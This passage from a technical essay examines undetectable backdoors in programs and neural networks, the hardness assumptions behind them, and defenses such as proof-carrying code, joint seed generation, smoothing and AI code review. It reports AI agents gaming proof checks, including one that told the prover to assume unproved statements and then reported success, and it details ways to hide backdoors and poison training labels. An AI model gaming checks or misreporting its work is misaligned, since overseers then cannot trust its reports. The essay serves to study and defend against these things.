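The guarantee from Bogdanov and colleagues holds against people who can read the weights, but it covers only the model as delivered. Suppose a thief adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every first-layer weight. The network would work almost as before, but the sums of z would rise from nearly zero to about 1% of their usual size, and a strict check would fail. The thief could also plant a new vector in the stolen layer using the maker's method. With 784 inputs, this would typically move each weight by a few hundredths and raise the original vector's sums to about 4% of their usual size, so the thief would have the more convincing proof of ownership.

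Even for an unaltered model, z is evidence only of who generated the random weights in the first layer. Someone else could copy that layer, train new layers on top of it and sell the result, and the original maker's vector would still pass the check.

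## How firm the hardness assumptions are

Every cryptographic backdoor described so far relies on some problem being hard, but nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. Some of the assumptions are much safer than others. Researchers have attacked some for decades and others for only a few years, and in 2026 AI systems began attacking them too.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on which kinds of hard problem exist:

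1. In *Algorithmica*, every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve (P = NP). Anyone who can read the hashed payment program can quickly find its trigger.
2. In *Heuristica*, hard instances exist, but finding one takes about as long as solving it.
3. In *Pessiland*, it is easy to generate hard instances, but not together with their solutions.
4. In *Minicrypt*, one-way functions exist, and so do signatures and pseudorandom generators, but public-key encryption does not.
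5. In *Cryptomania*, public-key encryption exists too.

Cryptographic hiding works only in Minicrypt and Cryptomania. Most cryptographers think we live in Cryptomania, but even a proof that P differs from NP would rule out only Algorithmica. Going from that proof to the one-way functions that Minicrypt requires looks difficult. Bogdanov and Trevisan showed that one standard kind of reduction can't turn the worst-case hardness of an NP-complete problem into average-case hardness, unless a widely believed conjecture is false.

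### What worst-case results leave open

Aaronson reported on his blog that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on November 23, 2026, with versions for the proof checker Lean. The theorem concerns the *permanent* of a matrix. If a 2 × 2 matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n matrix, each is a sum of n! products. A shortcut gives the determinant in about n³ steps, but by the theorem, no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in polynomially many steps.

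This doesn't even rule out Algorithmica, because computers can do more than add and multiply. For example, they can inspect the individual bits of a number.

If someone proved that the permanent is hard for all computers, even modulo a large prime, then random instances would be hard too, by an argument that Richard Lipton published in 1991. For any n × n matrix A and a random matrix R, the permanent of A + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, so its values at t = 1, 2, …, n + 1 determine its value at t = 0, which is the permanent of A. Each of those n + 1 matrices is random on its own, so a fast method that worked on nearly all random matrices could be used to compute the permanent of every matrix.

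Even that would not help a dishonest maker. Suppose the payment program stored a random 200 × 200 matrix and approved any amount if the reference number matched the matrix's permanent. The maker has no known way to generate a random matrix together with its permanent, so they couldn't use the backdoor. The program would also have no quick way to check the number.

Worst-case problems can also turn out to be easier than assumed without exposing any secrets. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Anthropic published its own disproof hours later. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*, the complexity theorist Ryan Williams asked OpenAI whether the result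 affected encryption, and the company had checked and was reasonably sure it did not.

Even a subexponential 3-SAT solver could be slower than brute force at inverting a hash. The 3-SAT problem needs roughly one variable for each logic gate in the hash computation, which can mean 100,000 variables. If a solver took, for example, 2^(s/log₂ s) steps for s variables, it would need about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2²⁵⁶ for trying every 256-bit secret.

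### Ranking the assumptions

| Assumption, firmest first | Backdoors that need it | Would solving random instances solve the worst case? | Under attack since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some one-way function exists | Hashed and signed payment programs; signature backdoor for any model | Not in general | 1970s |
| Problems on unstructured lattices are hard | Cosine networks; networks with a compressing first layer | Yes, for every lattice | About 1982 |
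| Planted clique is hard | ReLU network based on Sparse PCA | No reduction known | 1990s |
| All four assumptions behind iO hold | Obfuscated networks | Only for some of the four | 2020, as a set |

One-way functions come first because each of the other assumptions implies that they exist. For example, planting a clique is quick, but finding it is slow if the planted clique conjecture is right. The order of the other assumptions is a judgement.

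### One-way functions and signatures

Leonid Levin described a specific function that is one-way if any function is. Roughly, it runs many short programs on separate parts of its input and outputs all the results, so inverting it means inverting all of them. It is useless in practice because the inputs would have to be enormous to make it secure.

Makers therefore have to pick a practical scheme, and may pick badly. HAWK, a lattice-based candidate in a NIST competition for signature schemes that resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The person overseeing the model was not an expert on lattices and mostly advised it on managing the project.

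HAWK relies on a lattice with a symmetry that nobody had exploited. Earlier researchers had proved that finding such a symmetry would allow an attack, but not that anyone could find one. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the attack reduced the number of steps needed to recover the signing key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. That version is only a practice target for attackers (The Hacker News, 2026), and the attack is still impractical against the full-size versions. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove much of HAWK's appeal. Its designers withdrew it from the competition, according to *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (The Block, 2026) and *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026).

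If the signed payment program had used HAWK-256, an inspector could now work out the maker's signing key. But the backdoor theorem holds for any secure signature scheme, including those built only from hash functions, which have longer signatures but no lattice to attack. The HAWK attack counts against one scheme and gives little evidence about whether one-way functions exist.

### Lattices with and without structure

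Researchers have been improving on the lattice algorithm LLL since 1982. The backdoors rely on lattice problems being hard to solve even approximately. The approximations are so loose that theorists have good reason to think these problems are not NP-hard, so a proof that P differs from NP would not secure the lattice assumption either.

In April 2024, Chen's *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (2024) seemed to threaten this assumption by announcing an efficient quantum algorithm for some versions of Learning With Errors, but other researchers soon found a fatal error in the ninth step. Chen had wrongly assumed that a wave function was periodic, as Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) explains. Had the algorithm worked, it would also have solved two standard problems on every n-dimensional lattice to within a factor of about n^4.5, which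 covers part of the range that lattice backdoors can draw on.

Most practical systems use *structured* lattices, which have a repeating pattern that makes keys shorter but that an attacker may be able to exploit. In ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that NIST published in 2024, 256 numbers determine a 256 × 256 block, because each row is the previous one shifted by one place, with the sign changed on the number that wraps around. An unstructured lattice would need 65,536 numbers for the same block.

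On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results found by unreleased Claude models. One gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on structured lattices in *quasi-polynomial* time, roughly n raised to a fixed power of log n. For large n, this is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential time. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic also released a formal version of the main claims in Lean.

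The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, assessed the work and found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be nearly enough to break the smallest versions of the two standards, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*. (NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives the figure as "21000" quantum bits, apparently because the superscript was lost.) MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that Cloudflare's researchers also concluded that the attack would need quantum hardware far beyond anything that exists.

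The new algorithm's advantage appears as the blocks get larger, but the two standards keep every block at 256 × 256 and get more security by using more blocks. The panel still expects others to improve the attack soon, and Anthropic has less long-term confidence in structured lattices than before. IT-Administrator also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that take slightly less than exponential time, need no quantum computer, and build on the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis.

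The neural network backdoors rely on the hardness of problems on unstructured lattices. The reductions by Bruna and colleagues and by Vafa and Vaikuntanathan start from arbitrary lattices, so the backdoors are safe as long as these problems are hard on some lattices, even if they turn out to be easy on all structured ones. A maker would have little reason to use structured weights, because the weights in an honestly made network are independent random numbers and an inspector would notice rows that were shifted copies of one another.

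The November news was good for unstructured lattices. Anthropic wrote that the other three papers raised its confidence in these lattices, and the panel agreed that the papers strengthen the theory. In a statement that thezvi quotes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the panel adds that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured systems and no better classical attack on mainstream systems, structured or unstructured. The panel calls this "meaningful evidence" for the security of unstructured lattices against quantum computers.

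A failed attack is stronger evidence the harder the attacker tried, and the panel also asks AI companies to publish how much effort went into such attacks. The panel's members are experts, but some have a stake in the subject. The member list in IT之家's *松口气* (2026) includes Vaikuntanathan, as well as Aayush Jain and Huijia Lin, who helped construct iO.

### Planted clique

Nobody has found a reduction from worst-case problems to planted clique, so an algorithm could still exploit some peculiarity of random graphs to solve it. Since 1998, the best efficient methods have needed a clique of about √N people in a group of N, up to constant factors. In a group of a million, that is about 1,000 people, while the largest clique that arises by chance has fewer than 40.

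Planted clique is also easier than the lattice problems are thought to be. We can find the clique by trying every group of about 2 log₂ N people, instead of every group of K. If everyone in such a group is friends with each other, they almost certainly belong to the planted clique, and the people who are friends with all of them make up the rest. This takes quasi-polynomial time even on an ordinary computer.

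The main evidence for the conjecture is a set of proofs that several broad families of algorithms fail. Similar proofs had suggested that it was hard to find a hidden list of +1s and −1s in an otherwise random subspace. In 2022 Ilias Zadik and colleagues showed that LLL, an algorithm those proofs didn't cover, solves this problem efficiently. No comparable algorithm is known for planted clique, but the proofs don't rule one out.

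### The bundle behind obfuscation

The 2020 construction of iO fails if any of its four assumptions is false. If each independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 66%. Learning With Errors has a worst-case reduction from lattice problems, but the assumptions about mostly exact equations and very simple pseudorandom generators have no such support.

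The fourth assumption, that discrete logarithms are hard, is in between. To find the x for which P = xQ, we can add a random multiple rQ to P and solve the resulting random instance, whose answer is x + r. So on any given curve, random instances are as hard as the worst ones. But this doesn't show that discrete logarithms are hard on that curve.

Jain, Lin and Sahai later removed Learning With Errors from the list of assumptions. That leaves fewer assumptions that could fail, but the one they removed has the best support. The obfuscator by Cini and colleagues avoids discrete logarithms but relies partly on NTRU, a problem about structured lattices, so the November algorithm is a more direct reason for concern about this obfuscator than about the neural network backdoors.

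If the bundle failed, iO might still exist. It exists even in Algorithmica, where an obfuscator could replace each circuit with the alphabetically first circuit of the same size and behaviour. Equivalent circuits of the same size would then all be obfuscated to the same circuit, but an inspector could still find any trigger quickly. This is why the backdoor theorems assume one-way functions as well as iO.

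### Re-examining artifacts after an assumption fails

Undecidability and limits based on total variation distance will hold whatever algorithms or machines people invent, but cryptographic hiding lasts only until someone finds a good enough attack.

Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) describes "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which someone records encrypted traffic to read it once quantum computers are powerful enough. IBTimes UK's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AI Firms Issue Joint Statement Backing Post-Quantum Encryption* reports that the NSA warned in December 2026 that adversaries were already collecting such data. An inspector could similarly keep an exact copy of every delivered artifact and a log of the inputs it received for later inspection.

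What a later examination could reveal depends on how the maker hid the backdoor:

- In the hashed payment program, inverting the hash would give the secret number, and the inspector could search old payment records for it.
- In a cosine network, an efficient algorithm for Continuous Learning With Errors could recover the key, which would prove tampering.
- In a network with a compressing first layer, a better lattice algorithm could find a working vector, but this would be almost no evidence of tampering, because honest networks usually contain one too.
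- A serial number encrypted with a one-time pad would reveal nothing, unless someone found the key.

The signed payment program is a special case because its code contains the public key. An inspector with the code can check old requests for valid signatures today, without breaking any cryptography. Checking early is better because once outsiders can forge signatures, a valid one no longer shows that the maker was involved.

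If the assumption fails, outsiders can also use the backdoor in any copy still running, and the first people to break it may not announce it. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government but are not publishing their methods. They say the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

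Two days earlier, as thezvi reports, Google and Mozilla had announced that they would stop using P-256, the elliptic curve used by the version of Dual EC with 240-bit outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic have not said whether discrete logarithms on that curve have become easier to compute. If they have, whoever holds the method can work out the secret number d for the official Dual EC points, while an inspector without the method is in the same position as in 2007.

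## Changing the audit: proofs, shared randomness and repair without detection

The limits described so far apply to an inspector who receives a finished artifact and has to judge it unaided. But customers can often require a proof with the artifact, take part in making it, or run it in a way that gives a backdoor, if there is one, little chance to work.

### Admitting only what someone can prove safe

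A gatekeeper rarely has to sort every program into safe and unsafe. Pérez-Acle separates the programs a gatekeeper must admit from those it merely may admit. He proves that a gatekeeper which always gives an answer can do its job exactly when some decidable set contains every program it must admit and none it must refuse. If the gatekeeper may keep a program waiting forever, the set need only be confirmable.

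Rice's theorem is therefore a problem only for a gatekeeper with demanding obligations, such as admitting every safe program. If the customer needs only programs that load a number and return it, a text search recognises them all. Useful sets of programs lie between these extremes and leave out some safe programs. The crudest filter for confidentiality admits a machine only if it contains no instruction to publish anything. Among Pérez-Acle's small machines, it accepted 35.3% of the compliant three-state machines and 10.9% of the compliant five-state ones.

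Linux's eBPF verifier enforces a set of this kind. The programs it checks run inside the kernel, where they might filter network traffic, and a stray memory access there could crash the machine or expose data. Before a program runs, the verifier follows the paths it could take and tracks what each register might contain. It rejects the program unless it can show that every memory access stays within bounds and that the program finishes. Developers sometimes have to add a redundant check to a safe program so that the verifier can show that it is safe.

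The verifier checks general rules about memory and termination, so a traffic filter that secretly lets one attacker's packets through can satisfy all of them.

In *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula introduced in 1997, the customer publishes a policy and the maker delivers the program with a proof that it complies. The customer's software works out from the program's text exactly which statement needs proving, then checks that the proof establishes it. This check is mechanical, though finding the proof may take the maker great ingenuity. The customer doesn't have to trust the maker or the delivery route. If somebody alters the program or the proof on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still complies.

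### Why a proof defeats a hidden key

Suppose the bank demands a proof that the payment program never approves a payment above the payer's limit. In the hashed version, this claim is false because some reference number makes the program approve any amount. A sound proof system has no proofs of false statements, so the maker can't supply one, however well the hash conceals the number. The maker can't supply a proof for the signed version either, because a valid signature exists for every over-limit payment, even though only the maker can produce it.

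Cryptographic hiding makes the counterexample hard to find, but the inspector here only has to notice that the proof is missing or fails the check.

The theorems about undetectable backdoors show that no efficient test can tell those tampered artifacts from clean ones. This approach is consistent with them because an honest maker now also delivers a proof, and producing it requires knowing how the artifact was made. If an efficient method could find proofs for clean artifacts from the artifacts alone, it would expose the backdoor, just as an efficient verifier of robustness would. Where a backdoor is undetectable, honest makers must therefore develop the artifact and its proof together, and for some kinds of artifact there may be no practical way to do so.

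In other cases even an honest maker cannot prove the statement that would rule out a backdoor, because it is false. Networks with a compressing first layer nearly always give almost the same output for some inputs that are far apart, so the statement that no such inputs exist is false for honest networks too. Likewise, nobody can prove that no secret multiple relates the points in Dual EC, because one exists for every choice of points. To be safe from these backdoors, a customer needs some control over how the maker picks the numbers.

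### What a specification leaves out

A proof shows only that a program meets its *specification*, the precise statement of what the program must do, so the maker can exploit any choice the specification leaves open. The rule about limits doesn't restrict who receives the money, so a program could obey it and still divert small payments to an accomplice. A fuller specification would fix that, but if it allows each copy of the program to have a random serial number, the maker can still hide a message in that number with a one-time pad.

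Gaps like this also arise by accident. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a programming language designed for proofs. In the code for remote logins, an agent swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because nobody had specified the formula. The mistake surfaced when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH. A malicious maker would look for an omission that no routine test exposes.

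For most of the modules in that collection, the agents proved only that the code was free of run-time errors such as reading outside the allowed memory. Even a proof that a program computes the right outputs doesn't establish how long it takes. A program can leak secrets through its timing, so Philipp had to test for that separately.

So people still have to read the specification. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* estimates that a full cryptographic protocol can require a human to audit a thousand lines of formal statements. That is manageable, and much easier than checking the proofs by hand.

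For many learned models, nobody can write the specification. No formula defines which pictures show a cat or which applicants will repay a loan, which is why people train a model. A customer can still ask for proofs of narrower rules, or put a proven limit check around an unproven network. However, a backdoor can operate without breaking those rules.

The tools that check proofs can be wrong too. Verus, which verifies Rust programs, turns a program and its specification into logical queries and accepts the program if the solver z3 finds no counterexample. Philipp's *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports that z3 and four other solvers had defects, most of which made them miss counterexamples, and that three proof checkers could accept invalid proofs.

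AI agents add another risk, because they find the easiest way to get a proof accepted. One of Philipp's agents told the prover to assume the statements it had failed to prove, and then reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent began excluding pieces of code from the proof. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) also found that agents tend to weaken what they have to prove.

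Philipp's later system treats both the agents and the solvers as untrustworthy. It freezes each specification after review, lists every remaining assumption, and counts a solver's answer only if it comes with a certificate that a verified checker accepts. When Philipp planted defects to test the system, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that guard the process had six gaps that let some through. He then fixed those gaps. In an earlier version, someone could swap two exit commands in a checker so that it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof, and the altered checker still passed its own verification.

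These weaknesses are ordinary engineering problems, and independent checks reduce them. According to *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* in the Hindustan Times, programmers have written the core of the proof checker Lean in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in another.

### How much software AI can prove correct

Proof-carrying code used to be impractical for most software because proofs took experts years to write. The best-known example, the seL4 operating system kernel, has only about 8,700 lines of C, according to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026). AI has made proofs much less work to write.

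*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for code with proofs. Success rates were 82.2% in the language Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, with 43 whole software projects and a total of 2,705 specifications. Agents had 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove it correct in Lean. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 27 projects, and the runner-up finished eight.

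For a customer worried about hidden functionality, the number of finished projects matters more, because a backdoor could violate the specification that remains unproved. The missing proofs were also the hard ones, which depended on facts about the whole project. Ye and colleagues' grader rejected 14% of the best agent's unproved specifications as attempts to cheat.

With more time and some human guidance, agents have completed much larger projects. Philipp's SPARK collection has 77,700 lines of code, nearly all of it written by AI, and the prover accepted all 49,280 statements it had to check. One encryption module took about six hours of supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer who built something similar. Lean FRO (2026) reports that a proof about part of the compiler for the Move programming language took 27 working days with AI, while the estimate without AI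 was five to six months. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel agents translated an existing verified C compiler into Lean in six weeks.

The proofs are very long. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a project of 1.6 million lines that uses many Claude agents to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel. A team at Google DeepMind verified the encryption code of the messaging app Signal with about 6.5 million lines of Lean, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. The length hardly matters to the customer because a machine checks the proofs.

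Philipp's proofs concern source code, so a faulty or malicious compiler could still add something afterwards. The DeepMind team's Signal proof closes this gap because it applies to the compiled program that the processor runs.

Requiring a proof before purchase is becoming realistic for small, critical programs with clear specifications. It remains unrealistic for large language models, mainly because nobody can say precisely what such a model should do.

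### Choosing the random numbers together

The white-box backdoors in neural networks depend on the maker's control over random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies: the customer supplies the randomness, the maker proves that it is genuine, or several parties generate it together. Two parties can do this by a method known as *coin flipping*:

1. The maker picks a long random string and sends its hash. This commits the maker to the string without revealing it.
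2. The customer picks another random string and sends it.
3. The maker reveals the first string, and the customer checks it against the hash.
4. Both flip the bits of one string wherever the other has a 1, and use the result as a *seed*.

The seed is random if either party chose honestly. This time the hardness assumption protects the customer, because a maker who could find a second string with the same hash could influence the seed. The maker can still refuse to reveal the string if the result is inconvenient, so the customer shouldn't allow unlimited restarts. If other people will rely on the model, joint generation is also better than letting the customer choose the seed alone, because a customer who did so could plant a backdoor.

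A public procedure expands the seed into the random weights. In both the cosine networks and the networks with a compressing first layer, training never changes these weights, so the customer can regenerate them and compare. For a layer with a million inputs and 1,000 sums, the customer must generate a billion random numbers, which takes an ordinary computer seconds or minutes. The customer doesn't have to solve a lattice problem, because the comparison doesn't involve searching for a backdoor. The comparison rules out a planted key in that layer, though the maker could still put a signature check in a later one.

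The designers of a published standard have no single customer with whom to choose constants at random, so they often derive them from a simple public formula. The constants in SHA-256, a widely used hash function, come from the cube roots of the first 64 prime numbers. Designers still have some freedom, because many formulas look equally natural. A designer who tried a million of them could find constants with a weakness that affects only one choice in a million.

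That isn't nearly enough freedom to plant the keys described here. Suppose a maker wants a particular vector to shrink all 250 sums of a random layer to a tenth of their usual size or less. The chance that a random layer does this is about 1 in 10²⁷⁵, so even a million attempts would almost certainly fail. Deriving Q publicly would likewise have protected the users of Dual EC.

### Checking that training happened as agreed

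Most modern networks adjust all their weights during training, so the customer can't compare the finished weights with a seed. Instead, the customer needs evidence that the maker ran the agreed training on the agreed data, starting from the agreed seed. They must settle on the data before the seed is known, or the maker could tailor the data to it.

Repeating the whole training would provide that evidence but would take as much computation as the original. To reduce the work, the maker can save the weights at regular intervals and commit to all of them, and the customer can then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of training. This catches widespread cheating but usually misses an isolated substitution. If the maker swaps in different weights during one stretch out of 1,000, a customer who repeats ten stretches has a 1% chance of noticing.

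Cryptographic proofs of computation avoid this problem. The maker produces a proof that covers every step of the training, and the customer can check it with far less work than the training took. However, Goldwasser and colleagues wrote in 2022 that producing such a proof takes the maker considerably more work than the computation itself, which is a heavy burden when the computation is already demanding.

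Their more basic objection is that verified training helps a customer who knows exactly what training to ask for and lacks only the computers. A customer who hires a firm for its expertise lets the firm choose the data and method, and a proof that the firm used them as stated doesn't show that it chose them honestly.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that a maker installs only through the labels of a model's training examples. A rule determines which inputs trigger the backdoor, and training teaches the model that rule. The training procedure is therefore a way to learn the rule from examples, and anyone with equally many labelled examples can run it again to get a working copy of the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the maker can't install the backdoor this way either.

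Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, but neither did better than chance when learning the rule meant solving a problem closely related to Learning With Errors.

In the argument, the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which an inspector who has never seen the backdoor in use lacks. The argument doesn't cover training inputs that the maker has crafted around a secret. But it means that a customer who controls the randomness and can verify the training removes the channels that the provably undetectable backdoors in random weights rely on.

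### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer who has no proof and no control over training can still change how the model is used. *Randomised smoothing* runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and averages the outputs. If two inputs are close together compared with the size of the noise, the distributions of their noisy copies have a small total variation distance, so no model can give them very different averages, however its maker designed it.

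Suppose outputs run from −1 for "refuse" to 1 for "approve", and the noise has standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Moving the input a distance of σ/4 then changes the average output by at most about 0.2. This bound holds for every model and needs no hardness assumption.

Smoothing reduces accuracy because the noise also blurs the correct answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for evenly spread inputs, it adds an error of at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of input coordinates and L is the maximum rate at which the correct answer changes with the input. With 10,000 coordinates, σ = 1 and L = 0.001, the added error could reach 0.2, while the protection covers input changes of length up to about 0.25.

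A maker who knows σ can design a backdoor that needs larger changes. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can also make the signature backdoor survive noise that is small compared with the change it uses. Smoothing does not help with the cosine networks, because noise strong enough to mask the key would shrink the average output of every hidden unit to almost zero.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that smoothing also fails if a maker corrupts the answers throughout the region around a chosen input, because the average there is then wrong too. In their example, a tax authority buys a model that selects suspicious returns. Smoothing might stop the maker from selling small edits that get any return approved, but not from favouring the people on a secret list.

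Their own method uses an idea from the 1980s called *random self-reducibility*, and it never relies on the model's answers near the suspicious input. The idea is easiest to see on a clock with N hours. Suppose the correct answer to x is always some fixed multiple of x, and the model is right on 99% of inputs, but its maker chose where it is wrong. To find the answer to x, we pick a random hour u, query the model on x + u and on u, and subtract the second answer from the first. Each query is completely random on its own, so both answers are right at least 98% of the time, whatever x is. If we repeat this with new random values of u and take the most common result, it is almost always correct.

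Real data don't wrap around, so x + u might not be a valid input. For linear functions, the method therefore picks two random points on a line through x, so that each point on its own is evenly distributed over the valid inputs. It extends the line through the model's two answers to estimate the answer at x. It repeats this many times and takes the median estimate. The method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of inputs.

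But extending the line magnifies errors. To guarantee an answer within δ for a model with n inputs, the model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) almost everywhere. If a pricing model has 1,000 inputs and the customer can tolerate an error of $100, the model has to be right to within half a cent on nearly all inputs. The maker can still choose the answer within that $100 margin. A second version removes this bias when the noise in the true data isn't malicious, and a third handles polynomials, with larger errors.

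For functions of yes-or-no inputs, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can clean the whole model at once. Any such function is a weighted sum of *parities*, each of which depends on whether an odd or even number of certain inputs are "yes". Suppose the true function uses only parities with large weights, as shallow decision trees do. Any accurate model must then give substantial weight to the same parities, wherever the maker put the exceptions. A standard algorithm finds these parities by querying the model, and the customer estimates their weights from fresh data to rebuild the model. The total variation distance between the rebuilt model's distribution and a clean model's is negligible, whatever model the maker delivered.

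The customer can easily test whether the delivered model is accurate on average, but has to assume that the truth belongs to one of these simple classes. That limits the value of the results, because a customer who knows that the truth is roughly linear can usually fit a linear model without outside help. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

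Many customers train a delivered model further on their own data, but this may not erase a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one that computes the same function and that ordinary gradient descent never changes. The idea resembles running three copies of a network and using the middle answer. Changing one weight affects only one copy, so the middle answer stays the same. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the answer responds to a small change in that weight alone, so it leaves all the weights unchanged.

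A customer who sees that no weight changes during training has good reason to be suspicious, so a careful maker would protect only the part that checks signatures and let the rest learn normally. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether backdoors hidden in random weights can be made to survive training in the same way. The known backdoors of this kind look fragile, because they depend on precise relations among the weights that even small adjustments disturb.

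## Which limits bind in audits of code, models and hardware

Few suppliers deliver a proof with their product or let the customer help choose the random numbers. An auditor usually gets the finished artifact and perhaps some records of how the maker produced it. The main obstacle then depends on the kind of artifact.

### Source code: more than anyone can read

None of the three limits need stop an inspector who has readable source code and may reject anything unclear, although the practical difficulty is the volume of code. The programs in the undecidability proofs, the hashed trigger and obfuscated code all look odd, so a customer can send them back without working out what they do.

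*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days. The original had 535,496 lines, and the port added just over a million. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) found that 200 lines an hour or less is an effective rate for reviewing code. At that rate, one person would need about 2,700 hours to review the original and 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work, to review the port. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to write the port by hand, so reviewing it would take nearly as much work as writing it.

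Even a careful reader would miss many defects. The programmers in Kemerer and Paulk's data found more than half of the defects in their code, but they were looking for unintentional mistakes in their own small programs. Reviewers who read faster find fewer defects. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco, conducted by a company that sells review software. It recommends reading at most 400 to 500 lines an hour, for about an hour at a time, and concludes that anyone who reviews more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. At its peak, Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute. It would take 390 people, each reading 200 lines an hour, to keep up with that.

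Sumner therefore left most of the reading to other copies of Claude. Two of them reviewed every piece of code. They saw only the changes, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner checked that they were catching real discrepancies, read a lot of the code himself, and ran Bun's test suite, which makes more than a million checks. He also had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, which is a practical version of refusing unclear code.

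This seems to have worked well for honest mistakes. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. It would work less well against hidden functionality, because a test suite checks the behaviour people asked for, and code that misbehaves only on a secret trigger would pass. It would also be doubtful whether copies of the model that wrote the code could be trusted to check it if that model were the suspect. But a translation is easier to audit than new software, because the inspector can compare the two versions and question every line that has no counterpart.

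One of the 19 regressions shows how hard it is to infer intent from a bug. Bun's Zig code performed a necessary step inside a check that always runs. The similar-looking check in Rust disappears from the version that users receive, along with any code inside it. The step therefore ran in developers' tests but not in the released version. There is no sign that anybody did this on purpose, but a maker who wanted a deniable flaw would want one like this.

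### How often reviewers catch planted flaws

In *CyberDual*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had AI agents plant exploitable bugs in maintenance work on 14 open-source libraries, then asked three AI reviewers to find and repair them. Each reviewer caught between 85% and 91% of the 1,088 planted bugs, and fewer than 3% got past all three. A reviewer from a second company caught about two thirds of the bugs a Claude reviewer missed, so it makes sense to use reviewers from different companies. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often the reviewers rejected harmless changes, so it isn't clear how much honest work such a system would delay.

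A reviewer can also block a bad change for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 89 malicious and 50 harmless changes. On 31 of the malicious ones, the paper's tool and a widely used commercial reviewer blocked nearly the same number, but one version of the paper's tool correctly identified 1.38 times as many of the flaws. If the maker then repairs the wrong thing and resubmits, the flaw is still there.

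*Not In My Git Yard* presents Lily, a tool that runs the old and new versions of a program instead of reading them. Lily feeds the new version automatically generated inputs for ten minutes and records which kinds of request each run makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if an input produces a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the old version doesn't produce on the same input. Lily caught 90% of backdoored changes and 83% of backdoored releases, with false alarms on 0.2% of safe changes and 4.3% of safe releases.

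If one release in 1,000 contained a backdoor, Lily would raise about 50 false alarms for every real one. Each alarm points to fewer than a dozen lines of code, though, so one person could check them all in an afternoon. A more serious problem is that Lily would miss the backdoor in the payment program. An improper approval probably makes the same requests to the operating system as a proper one, and in the hashed version, ten minutes of generated inputs would almost certainly not include the trigger.

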